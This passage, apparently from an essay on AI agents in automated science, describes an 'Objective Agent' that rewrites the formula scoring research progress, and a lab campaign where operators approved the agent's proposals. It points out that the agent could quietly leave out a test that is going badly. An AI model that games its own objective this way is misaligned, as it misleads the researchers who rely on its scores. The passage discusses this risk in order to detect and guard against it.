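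*Scientific discovery as meta-optimization* (2026) uses a similar division of labour to search for better algorithms, entirely on computers. An "Objective Agent" reads the recent results and the existing objectives, then writes a new formula that should estimate the research goal more accurately. It can't change the schedule of tests, so it can't substitute easier ones. But its instructions let it base the formula on any test or combination of tests, so it could leave out one that is going badly. Detecting that requires a separate measure of the research goal.

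In the physical campaigns of *La Agente Óptima*, people made the final decisions. The agent proposed the new rule for failed readings, and the operator approved it. The operator later told the agent to optimize yield alone, and the agent prepared the new campaign, checked it without using the robot and waited for confirmation.

The agent could work out that a score of 180° was misleading, but it could not identify the lamp fault because nobody had told it about the lamp and it had no camera images. An agent that receives only scores may revise a sound objective when the problem is a broken instrument.
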